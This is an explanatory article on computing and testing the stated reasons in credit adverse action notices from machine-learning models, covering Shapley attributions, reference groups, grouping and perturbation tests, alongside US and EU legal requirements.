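# Checking a Model's Stated Reasons Before Applicants See Them: Faithfulness, Gaming and Approval

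## How a score becomes a list of reasons

An organisation that uses a statistical model to refuse someone a loan, a job interview or an insurance policy often has to state its reasons. This practice is most developed in consumer credit. A US lender that turns down an application, or makes certain other unfavourable decisions, must send the applicant an adverse action notice, which lists the principal reasons. Older credit models were tables of points for each characteristic, and staff could read the reasons more or less straight off the table. Lenders are now adopting machine-learning models in which the effect of one input depends on the values of others, so the reasons have to come from a second calculation, run after the model has produced its answer.

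*Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), a guide that the US research non-profit FinRegLab wrote with a working group of banks, includes the case of an applicant who owes 101% of the limit on cards and other revolving credit, and has averaged 99% over the past six months. The applicant also has $124,057.99 in unsecured debts, a bankruptcy within the last five years, and overdue payments (delinquencies) on both bank cards and store cards. Each of these facts enters the model as a feature, a single input. The model turns the features into a score that ranks applicants by their risk of default, and the lender compares the score with a threshold. Familiar US credit scores run from 300 to 850, with the safest borrowers at the top, but the calculations below use predicted risk, so a higher number is worse. This applicant's risk is above the threshold,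 and the lender now has to reduce the model's calculation to four or five lines of ordinary English, such as "too many recent delinquencies on credit card accounts".

A line like that raises three questions that people easily confuse, though a good answer to one doesn't guarantee a good answer to the others. The first is whether the reason is faithful to the model. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) uses "faithfulness" to mean how accurately an explanation represents what the model did with one particular input. The second is whether the reason fits the data and the world. If a model has picked up an accident of its training data, a perfectly faithful reason will report that accident. The third is what applicants will do with the reason. Someone who learns that they are using too much of their credit limit can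 lower that ratio by paying off debt or by getting a bigger limit.

Faithfulness is the hardest of the three to judge by eye, because a false reason can look sensible. According to FinRegLab, credit models often learn that the safest borrowers use a moderate share of their available credit and that very low use goes with more defaults. Suppose a lender's system prints "credit usage too high" whenever usage counts against an applicant. Someone who barely uses her cards may then receive that reason. Most loan officers would find it plausible, but it is wrong, and if she responds by using even less credit, her score may get worse. The system may have correctly calculated that usage counted against her and introduced the error only when it put that result into words.

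### Choosing whom to compare with

Every reason for refusal depends on a comparison between the applicant and a reference, even when the reference is left out of the notice. The lender first has to choose this reference, which may be a single profile or a group. The calculation then assigns each feature an attribution, a number for its share of the gap between the applicant's score and the reference score.

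In a purely additive model, a feature's attribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the reference value. Most of the disagreement over reference groups arises because a feature gets zero when the applicant matches the reference, however risky the feature is in itself.

According to FinRegLab, many lenders compare refused applicants with approved ones, overriding the default in common software, which compares them with a random sample of the data used to build the model. Others compare them with everyone who applied, the "through the door" population. US regulatory guidance describes two benchmarks, all applicants and those at or slightly above the passing score, and allows similar methods. Some lenders instead measure how far the applicant fell below the maximum attainable score, so that they do not have to redo the comparison when they move their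 threshold with the economy.

The choice of baseline affects which reasons are listed. All applicants together include many whom the lender will refuse, so a weakness that is common among them looks ordinary and earns a small attribution. Approved applicants include people who passed easily, so the score gap being explained is much wider than the gap the applicant had to close. Comparison with people near the threshold narrows the gap, but those people have weaknesses of their own, which hide the same weaknesses in the applicant. Comparison with the maximum score hides no weaknesses, but it counts every shortfall from perfection against the applicant, including shortfalls that most approved borrowers share.

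The same issue is more acute with a single reference profile. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the US bank Wells Fargo, reports that lenders commonly set the profile at or near the best value of each feature, and suggests that a percentile such as the median is more reasonable. It also considers the nearest point at which the applicant would have passed. That point shows the smallest sufficient change, but it differs between applicants, and the boundary it lies on is an estimate. Outside credit, a common shortcut is to set every feature to zero. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns against this because what zero means can be arbitrary. A zero card balance, for example, may belong to a careful borrower or to someone with no card.

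When a lender compares an applicant with a group, it computes attributions against each member and averages them. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) justifies this procedure mathematically. Comparing the applicant with the group's average profile instead gives the same attributions only for linear models.

On simulated credit records, the choice of reference group changed refused applicants' leading reason more often than the model's errors did. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, trained gradient-boosted trees, a model that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, and compared each refused applicant with 50 people who had only just passed. They chose the 50 either at random from the just-passing band or by taking those whom the model's trees treated most like the applicant. Switching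 between these two methods changed the leading reason for 32% of refused applicants. When the reference people stayed the same, the fitted model and the true risk formula behind the simulation gave the same leading reason for 93% of applicants.

One of their applicants shows how this happens. The applicant has an account 90 or more days overdue and uses 53% of a $30,809 limit. Each feature's contribution is measured in log odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment, because these models usually add up contributions on that scale. The randomly chosen near-passers also use 53% of their limits on average, but only about half of them have any delinquency. Against this group, delinquency contributes 1.87 to a total gap of 1.76, which is possible because other features offset part of it, and revolving credit contributes −0.07. The more similar near-passers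 all have delinquencies but use only 27% of their limits. Against them, the same model gives the same applicant a delinquency contribution of 0.61, and revolving credit becomes the largest contributor at 1.14. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the swing was the largest of its kind, so it doesn't show how much the reasons would change for a typical applicant.

In the first comparison, the second-largest attribution, 0.40, is for the age of the credit file, even though this applicant's oldest account is more than 24 years old. This is because the simulation deliberately makes young files less risky when card use is high, and the randomly chosen near-passers have much younger files. "Length of credit history" would be a faithful reason, but the applicant would probably think it was a mistake.

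### Splitting the gap among features

Once the reference is fixed, the gap between the applicant's score and the reference score has to be divided among the features. An invented example with just two features shows the difficulty. The scores are log odds of default, and the lender refuses anyone above −1.4, roughly a 20% chance of default.

| | Reference's missed payments | Applicant's missed payments |
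|---|---|---|
| Reference's card use | −3.0 | −2.0 |
| Applicant's card use | −2.5 | −0.5 |

The reference scores −3.0 and the applicant −0.5, a gap of 2.5. If we start from the reference and switch card use to the applicant's value first, the score rises by 0.5, and switching missed payments then adds 2.0. In the opposite order, missed payments add 1.0 and card use then adds 1.5. The contributions depend on the order because the two problems together raise the score by more than the sum of their separate effects. Averaging over both orders gives card use 1.0 and missed payments 1.5, which add up to 2.5. Each average includes half of the extra 1.0 that appears only when both problems are present.

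Nair and colleagues build their method up from this four-corner calculation and then show that it is a special case of a rule the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the gains of a cooperative game among its players. For a set *K* of features, the Shapley value of feature *k* is

$$\phi_k=\sum_{S\subseteq K\setminus\{k\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|K|-|S|-1)!}{|K|!}\,\bigl[f(x_{S\cup\{k\}},\,r)-f(x_S,\,r)\bigr]$$

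*S* is a set of features already switched to the applicant's values, and *f*(*x*<sub>S</sub>, *r*) is the score of a hybrid record with the applicant's values for the features in *S* and the reference's values *r* for the rest. The bracket is the change in score when feature *k* is switched too. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *k*. With two features, each bracket has a weight of one half, as in the table. With three, the weight is one third when *k* is switched first or last, and one sixth for each of the two features that can come before *k* when it is switched second.

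The values always add up to the gap, and a feature that the model does not use gets zero. Computing them exactly takes one model run for every subset of features, or 1,024 runs for ten features and about a million for twenty. Nair and colleagues regard even the larger number as tractable. With a reference group, the work grows in proportion to the number of members. For tree models, lenders mostly use algorithms that exploit the structure of the trees, and FinRegLab names the Interventional Tree Explainer as a frequent choice.

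*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows that several different calculations are called Shapley values, and that their results differ widely depending on what "switching off" a feature means. This weakens a defence lenders often give for using Shapley values, which cites a theorem that no other rule satisfies a certain short list of fairness conditions. Baseline Shapley, the version above, substitutes the reference's value. Another version averages the model's output over people who share the applicant's values on the features already switched on, so it can credit one feature with the effect of another that is correlated with it. In a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten features, that version gave non-zero attributions to the other seven. In lending, it could cause an adverse action notice to list a factor that played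 no part in the score.

Neural networks have their own method. Integrated Gradients moves from the reference to the applicant in a straight line, changing all features at once, and adds up how steeply the score responds to each feature along the way:

$$IG_k=(x_k-r_k)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(r+\alpha(x-r)\bigr)}{\partial x_k}\,d\alpha$$

These values also add up to the gap. The method needs a smooth model, and a tree model's output changes in steps, with no useful slope, so the two kinds of model get different tools. The tools can also divide a joint effect differently, even when both are calculated correctly. If the joint effect is card use multiplied by the square of missed payments, with both running from 0 to 1, baseline Shapley still splits it in half, while Integrated Gradients gives one third to card use and two thirds to missed payments.

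The even split can also keep important reasons off the notice, as Shanklin and colleagues show with an invented applicant. A short credit history and high card use together raise the log odds by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. Baseline Shapley assigns 2 each to history and card use, so a notice with room for two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting the card-use figure alone would lower the log odds by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors. If that figure were an error in the credit file, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. Ranking features by what correcting each one alone would achieve has a different flaw. If a penalty applies when *either* of two things is wrong, and both are, fixing one leaves the penalty in place, so that ranking would give neither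 any weight.

### Adding up by reason

For the applicant with the overdue cards, FinRegLab lists the eight features with the largest Shapley values, measured against a reference group of approved borrowers.

| Feature | Applicant's value | Attribution | Reason it belongs to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank card delinquencies, last 30 days | 2 | 0.20 | Card delinquencies |
| Store card delinquencies, last 30 days | 1 | 0.20 | Card delinquencies |
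| Bank card delinquencies, last 90 days | 6 | 0.15 | Card delinquencies |
| Store card delinquencies, last 90 days | 3 | 0.15 | Card delinquencies |
| Revolving utilisation today | 101% | 0.10 | Credit utilisation |
| Total unsecured credit outstanding | $124,057.99 | 0.10 | Unsecured balances |
| Bankruptcies, last five years | 1 | 0.10 | Recent bankruptcies |
| Average revolving utilisation, last six months | 99% | 0.10 | Credit utilisation |

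Guidance discourages listing more than four or five reasons on a notice. If the lender took the top four features, all four reasons would be about late card payments. The applicant would learn nothing about the maxed-out cards, the size of the debt or the bankruptcy. Adding a fifth reason would not help much, because four features tie for fifth place.

So the lender adds up the attributions by reason, sorts the totals and prints the largest. Delinquencies come to 0.7, utilisation to 0.2, unsecured balances to 0.1 and bankruptcy to 0.1, and all four now fit. Grouping also makes the results more stable, because a machine-learning model may use many features that measure nearly the same thing and divide the weight among them partly by chance. Nair and colleagues saw this in a simulated card portfolio, where a refused applicant's inquiries over 12 months had an attribution of 1.010 and card inquiries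 over 24 months only 0.186. The second figure may have been low because the two features were highly correlated. Treated as one factor, they had an attribution of 1.173, which is easier to interpret and explain.

The totals depend heavily on how the lender groups the attributions, though. If it had kept bank cards and store cards apart, which is just as defensible, delinquencies would take the first two lines at 0.35 each, utilisation would take the third at 0.2, and unsecured balances and the bankruptcy would tie for fourth. A four-line notice would have to omit one of them, even though the model and every attribution would be unchanged.

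When the Shapley values of the features in each group are added up, the sums still account for the whole gap. FinRegLab calls this step valid because Shapley values can be summed and retain their meaning. But Sudjianto and Burakov point out that a group's sum generally differs from the Shapley value the group would get if all its features switched together. Shapley's rule shares a joint effect equally among the features involved, so summing gives a group more credit when more of those features belong to it. For example, when an effect needs three features at once and two of them are in the same group, summing gives that group two thirds of the effect, while treating the group as one player gives it half.

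*Why Groups Matter* (Chen, Chen and Ye, 2024) gives an example in which this becomes absurd. A lender can store late payments as two counts, those under three months late and those over, or as a total plus the count over three months. The information and the model's predictions are the same either way. The applicant in the example has 40 payments more than three months late and none less late, plus a third feature that alone is enough to push the predicted risk close to 1. The values for the two late-payment features add up to half of the predicted risk under the first method and two thirds under the second. Switching the two features together gives half under both methods. Part of the trouble is that the second method creates impossible hybrids, with 40 payments over three months late out of a total of zero late payments. Sudjianto and Burakov avoid such hybrids by keeping balance, limit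 and utilisation in one block, since utilisation is balance divided by limit.

The discrepancy may be small for a given lender. For one heavily indebted applicant in the example by Nair and colleagues, the three overdue-payment features total 4.546 when scored separately and 4.476 when scored as a group, out of a gap of about 5.9, and the leading reasons stay in the same order. Credit age changes more, from 1.565 to 1.785. It is the only feature in its group, but its score changes because other features have been merged. These figures come from one applicant in one simulated portfolio, so a lender would have to run the comparison on its own model.

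Owen values keep group scores and feature scores consistent. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes them as applying Shapley's idea in two stages, first between groups and then within each group. This means counting only the orders in which members of a group enter one after another. With features 1 and 2 in one group and feature 3 outside it, four of the six orders count, because the other two put feature 3 in the middle. The values inside a group then add up exactly to the group's own Shapley value. FinRegLab reports that some lenders have begun using Owen values for similar or correlated features. Lenders have to choose the groups before computing anything, and Naudot and colleagues caution that scores from two different groupings are not directly comparable.

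Grouping can also hide information. "Too many recent delinquencies on credit card accounts" does not show whether the delinquencies are on bank cards or store cards, and an applicant who has never missed a payment on a store card would want to know that the file lists three missed payments. Attributions of opposite sign cancel within a group, so two strong effects can produce a total too small for the reason to appear on the notice. When Sudjianto and Burakov find a large attribution for a broad group such as revolving credit, they cannot tell from it whether high utilisation, a high balance or a low limit drove the total, yet the notice has to name a specific reason. FinRegLab notes that, with rare exceptions, each feature should contribute to only one reason, and that correlation between two features is not enough to justify merging them.

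The last step is wording the reasons, which is where the woman with the barely used cards got her false reason. A positive attribution means that the applicant's value raised the predicted risk relative to the reference, but it doesn't show whether the value was too high or too low. Some lenders constrain the model so that a higher value of a given feature can never lower the predicted risk, which makes "too high" always the right phrase. When both extremes are risky, that constraint can make the model less accurate, and lenders may instead use separate features for the two ends or let the wording vary with the applicant's value.

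### Why lenders gave up on stand-in models

Early on, some companies trained a linear regression to predict their machine-learning model's outputs, then explained the regression with methods they already knew. FinRegLab says that such substitute models cannot accurately quantify the importance of individual variables in the original model, and that lenders should not use them to generate notices.

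A linear stand-in for the real model has one slope per feature, the same for every applicant. If risk is high at both ends of card use and low in the middle, that slope may point up, down or be close to flat, and it will be wrong for some applicants in every case. If it points up, for example, the stand-in will count low card use in an applicant's favour when the real model counted it against her. A linear stand-in also can't capture cases where high card use and missed payments together raise risk by more than the sum of their separate effects. It can therefore agree with the real model on most approvals and refusals and still give a particular applicant the wrong reason.

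A later technique called LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) tries to reduce this problem by fitting a separate simple model around each case. It generates artificial applicants, weights them by their similarity to the real one, and usually fits a straight line to the original model's outputs for them. The results are sensitive to the number of artificial applicants and to how the developer defines similarity. Nair and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a notice has to explain the difference between a refused applicant and an acceptable one, whose scores may be far apart. In their example, the refused applicant's default probability is 0.858 and the acceptable one's is 0.016. A line fitted close to the refused applicant may reveal very little about how the model behaves between the two. LIME is now used mainly as a benchmark for other tools.

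Some lenders instead constrain the scoring model itself so that people can follow it directly. This avoids mismatches between the scoring model and a second model used to explain it.

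## What the law requires of a stated reason

Federal law requires US lenders to give accurate reasons but doesn't prescribe how to compute them, which leaves lenders much freedom over reference groups, attribution rules and groupings. The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which Congress passed in 1974 to stop lenders discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 Congress added race, religion, age and other grounds, and gave refused applicants a right to reasons. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the legislative history, which lists short residence in the area, a recent change of job and over-extended finances as things an applicant would benefit from knowing.

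Regulation B, which implements the Act, gives a lender 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If the lender refuses, it must either state its specific reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. Under section 1002.9(b)(2), as BankersOnline reproduces it, the lender cannot say only that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

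### The official comments on scoring

The most detailed text on scoring models is in the official comments on Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, took over in 2011. Comment 9(b)(2)-2, in the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

Under comment 9(b)(2)-4, a lender that uses credit scoring may list only factors that the system scored, and it may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. The first requirement is hard to reconcile with the version of the Shapley value that can give credit to features the model never used. The second applies even when the applicant will not see how the factor relates to creditworthiness, and the comment gives "age of automobile" as an example. So if the length of a 24-year-old credit file was a principal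 reason for a refusal, the lender has to list it, even if it looks like a mistake.

Comment 9(b)(2)-3 is more lenient. A lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against someone, so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". For the woman who barely uses her cards, "credit usage" would therefore be an accurate reason, while "credit usage too high" would be false. A lender can easily avoid that error by leaving out the direction, but this doesn't help her much, because she would probably still guess that she was using too much credit.

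Comment 9(b)(2)-5 describes two sample methods for choosing the reasons. Both assume a model that awards points for each factor. The lender takes the average points that a comparison group earned on factor *k* and subtracts the applicant's points:

$$d_k=\bar{s}_k-s_k$$

The factors with the largest shortfalls become the reasons. One method compares the applicant with those whose total was at or slightly above the passing score, and the other with all applicants. The two methods can produce different reasons, as in this invented example with a passing score of 100.

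| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 45 | 25 | 35 | 15 |
| Card use | 15 | 25 | 10 | 35 | 20 |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 30 | 20 | 22 | 12 |

Both methods are approved, but if the notice has room for two reasons, the first lists payment history and length of credit history, while the second lists card use and payment history.

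The comment also accepts any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to either of these, and Shapley values and other attributions could qualify under this provision. It does not define "substantially similar", which could mean the same leading reason, the same four reasons in any order, or agreement for some share of applicants. The comments also don't set an accuracy metric, a maximum error rate or a test that a lender must run. They don't specify how large a factor's share must be to count as principal or how many reasons to give, although comment 9(b)(2)-1 states that more than four are unlikely to help.

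These comments carry more legal weight than ordinary guidance. According to the Federal Reserve version of the commentary, section 706(e) of the Act protects a lender that complies with the commentary in good faith. This protection probably encourages lenders to stay close to the sample methods, even where another method would describe their model better.

Many refusals don't come from a model alone. If an applicant fails the scoring stage, comment 9(b)(2)-7 requires the lender to give reasons from the score. If the applicant passes that stage and a loan officer then refuses, the reasons must come from the officer's review. If the score falls in a grey band and the officer refuses, the reasons must come from both. Some lenders also automatically refuse applicants with certain factors, such as a bankruptcy, and comment 9(b)(2)-8 requires them to disclose the factor that triggered the refusal.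 If the lender had such a rule for bankruptcies, its notice to the applicant with the maxed-out cards would have to list the bankruptcy, however small its attribution.

### A second list for the credit report

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) separately requires a lender to disclose that it relied on information from outside sources, such as a credit report. If it used a credit score, it must also disclose that score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent inquiries is one of them. The applicant learns which agency supplied the report and can get a free copy and dispute its contents.

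Under comment 9(b)(2)-9, neither disclosure satisfies ECOA. If the lender refused because of delinquent debts in the report, it has to give those debts as a reason. The key factors explain a credit score, which an outside company often calculated. The principal reasons explain the lender's decision, which may also depend on income or the size of the loan. An applicant can therefore receive two different lists that are both correct.

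### What changed in 2025 and 2026

For a few years, the CFPB explained how these duties applied to machine learning. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it took the position that a lender could not use a complex algorithm if doing so left the lender unable to give specific and accurate reasons. In Circular 2023-03, it warned lenders against picking the nearest item from a sample checklist when that item did not reflect the real reason.

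The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. In its notice in the Federal Register (2025), it gave general reasons: it wanted to issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced compliance burdens, it was cutting back enforcement, and it saw no reliance interests that compelled it to keep the documents. It did not argue there that either circular had misread Regulation B. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final", but said that while its review continues it will give low priority to action against firms that depart from the withdrawn guidance. Other federal regulators and state attorneys general keep their own powers.

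The regulator withdrew its explicit statement that complexity is no excuse, but the underlying text survived. Appendix C to Regulation B, in the August 2026 copy on CustomsMobile, still states that checking a reason on a sample form does not satisfy the duty if the listed reasons are not the factors the lender actually used. Comment 9(b)(2)-4 also still requires the actual reasons, with no exception for models that are hard to explain. I would therefore not read the withdrawal as making complexity an excuse.

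ECOA itself, which guidance cannot amend, still obliges lenders to give specific reasons.

The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, issued in April 2026, removed the "effects test" from the regulation. Under that test, applicants could challenge a neutral-looking practice because it disproportionately harmed a protected group. The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted lending programmes for disadvantaged groups. The changes took effect on 21 July 2026 and did not alter the notice duty. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) objects that the rule goes against 50 years of consistent authority. The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA allows effects-test claims, though it has allowed them under the Fair Housing Act.

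The amendment still affects what an applicant can do with a stated reason. An older comment described neutral factors in a scoring system as open to challenge under the effects test, so someone refused over "length of residence" could have argued that the factor disadvantaged people of a particular national origin. Regulation B no longer supports that argument. The stated reason is now useful mainly as evidence of intentional discrimination, such as when the lender approved similar applicants with equally short residence.

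### Colorado's duty beyond credit

Colorado will soon require explanations in many other settings. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* replaces the state's 2024 AI law, which never came into force, and applies from 1 January 2027. The new law covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. Davis Wright Tremaine noted in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the law (*Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026), but Zweifel-Keegan still gave the January date on 20 November (*A view from DC*, 2026).

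An organisation must announce its use of such a tool beforehand. Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, it must describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language, and explain how to find out what kinds of personal data the tool used and where they came from. The person affected can have factual errors corrected, though not opinions, predictions or scores, and can ask for human review where that is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have the authority to override the decision, must not default to the tool's output, and must be able to understand the main factors behind it.

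The requirement to give the affected person the organisation's principal reasons comes from the attorney general's draft of 11 August 2026, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), not from the statute itself. Under the draft, the principal reasons must be specific and accurate, and an organisation that cannot accurately explain them does not comply. This is close to the position that the CFPB withdrew. The organisation must also identify any inference a reason rests on and the data behind that inference, and disclose any risk score a reason rests on. One example is a tenant whose deposit doubled because the landlord scored them 82 out of 100 for likely property damage, based on rental history and credit score.

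The draft requires less detail. "Credit score and length of employment" counts as specific, and so does "health condition information", which would do little to help anyone find an error in a medical file. Like the federal comments, the draft sets no measure of accuracy.

A revised draft followed on 6 October, and the attorney general has until 1 January to adopt final rules, so the details may change. Lenders that already send federal notices will not need to send a second notice if they add the information Colorado requires about data and rights. The larger change is for employers, landlords and insurers that currently give no reasons.

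Trade secrets are exempt, but an organisation that withholds something on this ground must tell the person it has done so. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) says that even a disclosed score could help someone reverse-engineer a model. The Chamber wants organisations to disclose the categories of data behind a score instead of the score itself. That would protect the model, but applicants could not tell whether they missed the threshold by a little or a lot.

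### The European Union

EU law addresses the same problem through data protection. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. Article 15(1)(h) lets that person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Unlike a US adverse action notice, this information comes only on request, and the GDPR does not require a ranked list of reasons.

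In December 2023, the Court of Justice decided *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21), a dispute over whether a credit agency or the bank using its score had made the decision. The bank had refused a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. SCHUFA gave the applicant the score and an outline of its method, but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank decided. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant could be left without an explanation, because the agency would not owe one and the bank would not know how the score was produced.

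In February 2025, the Court ruled on what the explanation must contain in *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused CK a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that the company could instead tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

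That suggestion can produce different reasons than the US sample methods do. For the invented applicant whose short history and high card use raised the risk only in combination, the kind of explanation the Court described would probably start with card use, which the Shapley ranking left off the notice.

Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy, and an Austrian law generally denied access where it would endanger a business secret. The Court rejected such a general exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. In Colorado, by contrast, the organisation makes the first judgement itself and only has to tell the person that it has withheld something.

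Since 20 November 2026, the new Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) has given borrowers a more specific right. When a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, Article 18(8) entitles the consumer to human intervention. This includes a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, covering the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also give their own view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision. The right applies even if an employee signs off on the score, because the assessment only has to involve automated processing.

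Article 86 of the EU's AI Act applies more widely, to high-risk uses that include recruitment, credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance. It entitles an affected person to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, where other EU law does not already provide this. The Act as passed in 2024 set a start date of 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main high-risk requirements, until December 2027 at the latest for these uses. The provisions to be postponed did not include Article 86, but they did include a definition of high-risk systems that it depends on. If the postponement were adopted in those terms, someone could argue that the right has no practical effect until the definition applies.

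### Reasons for different purposes

The purpose of giving reasons differs among these laws. Under ECOA, it is partly to deter discrimination, since a lender that must state its reasons will find it harder to hide an unlawful one. ECOA's legislative history shows that applicants were also expected to learn from the reasons. The FCRA focuses more on errors in credit files, while the European rules and Colorado's right to human review help people contest a decision.

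One list of reasons can't serve all of these purposes equally well. Suppose a lender refuses someone with four factors against her: a bankruptcy four years ago (attribution 0.6), high card use (0.4), the default rate in her neighbourhood (0.3) and a missed store-card payment (0.2) that belongs to someone else. A two-line notice would list the bankruptcy and the card use. Card use is the factor she can act on. The store-card payment has the lowest attribution, but it is the only entry she could get removed quickly, and only she is likely to notice the error. A regulator looking for discrimination would most want to see the neighbourhood default rate, which may stand in for race. To challenge the decision, she would need to know which of the four factors, if changed, would have got her the loan, and that depends on how far she was from the approval threshold.

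Under comment 9(b)(2)-4, the lender must still list the bankruptcy and the card use because they were the principal reasons. It cannot replace either with something more useful to her, but it can add information. Colorado's draft rules expressly allow this. For example, an organisation may show how a person's result compares with other people's.

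## Testing reasons against the model

US law requires accurate reasons but sets no test of accuracy, so lenders have to choose their own. The most direct is a perturbation test, in which the lender edits an applicant's record and runs the model again. If a notice lists late card payments as a reason, the same applicant should get a better score with no late payments. This test can show whether a reason describes the model, but not whether late payments lead to default.

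### Swapping in a stronger applicant's record

FinRegLab sets out one version of the test in its 2026 framework, for a sample of applicants that the lender used to build or check the model:

1. Score everyone in the sample and generate their reasons in the same way as for real notices.
2. Keep the applicants whom the lender would refuse.
3. Take one refused applicant and one of their stated reasons, and draw a donor at random from the best applicants in the sample.
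4. Replace every feature behind that reason with the donor's values, leaving the rest of the record alone.
5. Score the edited record and generate its reasons. The score should improve, and the tested reason should fall in the ranking.
6. Repeat with other donors, and record the average improvement with a confidence interval.
7. Do the same for each reason on the notice, and for enough refused applicants to judge the whole system.

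In symbols, let *f* be the predicted risk, *x* the refused applicant, *G* the features behind the reason and *z*<sub>i</sub> the *i*-th of *m* donors. The improvement from one donor, and the average over all of them, are

$$\Delta_i=f(x)-f(z_{i,G},\,x_{-G}),\qquad \bar\Delta=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Delta_i$$

An approximate 95% confidence interval is the average plus or minus 1.96*s*/√*m*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the improvements and *m* is the number of donors. If 50 donors give an average improvement of 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.20, the interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.66. It accounts only for random variation in which donors the lender drew. Using 5,000 donors would make the interval ten times narrower but would not make the reason more accurate.

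FinRegLab runs one round of the test on the applicant with maxed-out cards and overdue payments. The donor has no delinquencies, so all four delinquency features become zero.

| Reason | Attribution before | Attribution after |
|---|---|---|
| Card delinquencies | 0.70 | 0 |
| Credit utilisation | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Unsecured balances | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Recent bankruptcies | 0.10 | 0.11 |

The delinquency reason disappears and the predicted risk falls, so the reason passes this test. The lender would then restore the delinquencies and test utilisation, followed by each remaining reason on the notice.

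The other three attributions rise slightly, although the applicant's debts and bankruptcy are the same as before. In a purely additive model, these attributions would not have changed. The rise suggests that the problems overlap, so that a maxed-out card adds less risk for someone already behind on payments than for someone who is up to date. The listed attributions fall by 0.64 in total, slightly less than the 0.70 originally attributed to delinquencies.

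The improvement can also be larger than the attribution. In the earlier two-feature example, replacing the missed payments with the reference's value lowers the log odds by 2.0, while their Shapley value is 1.5. The drop is larger because removing either problem removes the whole joint effect. Sudjianto and Burakov show that when the donor is also the reference, the perturbation test measures the change when a group of features switches last, while the Shapley value averages that change with those at every other point in the order. So a mismatch in size does not by itself mean that the attribution is wrong. FinRegLab wants testers to check the size of the effect as well as its direction, but it does not say how closely the size should match the attribution.

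#### Why the whole group, and why a real person

The example applicant has two bank card delinquencies in the last 30 days and six in the last 90. If the lender set only the 30-day count to zero, the record would still show six delinquencies in the last 90 days, and the score might hardly change. The reason would look weak because the test had removed only part of it. If the lender set only the 90-day count to zero, the record would be impossible, with two delinquencies in the last 30 days but none in the last 90.

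Taking all the values from one real applicant avoids both problems. It also preserves arithmetic relationships, such as the one between debt, income and their ratio, if all three features belong to the same reason. Averaging values from several donors would not preserve these relationships, because an average of ratios is generally not the ratio of the averages. However, a single donor's values may still fit badly with the rest of the refused applicant's record.

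#### What a pass is worth

The donors are the best applicants in the sample. A refused applicant will compare badly with them in many respects, so replacing almost any group of the applicant's features with theirs is likely to lower the predicted risk. The more demanding part of FinRegLab's method is to run the same test on reasons that ranked too low to appear on the notice. On average, these should produce smaller reductions than the listed reasons.

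The notice for Shanklin and colleagues' hypothetical applicant would fail this comparison. It leaves out card use, even though replacing card use improves the score more than replacing either of the listed reasons. The lender would therefore discover the omission by running the test.

The test can also reject a genuine reason, as in the earlier example of a penalty that remains until the applicant fixes both problems. A lender that sees no improvement after replacing one reason should therefore replace reasons in pairs before concluding that either is false.

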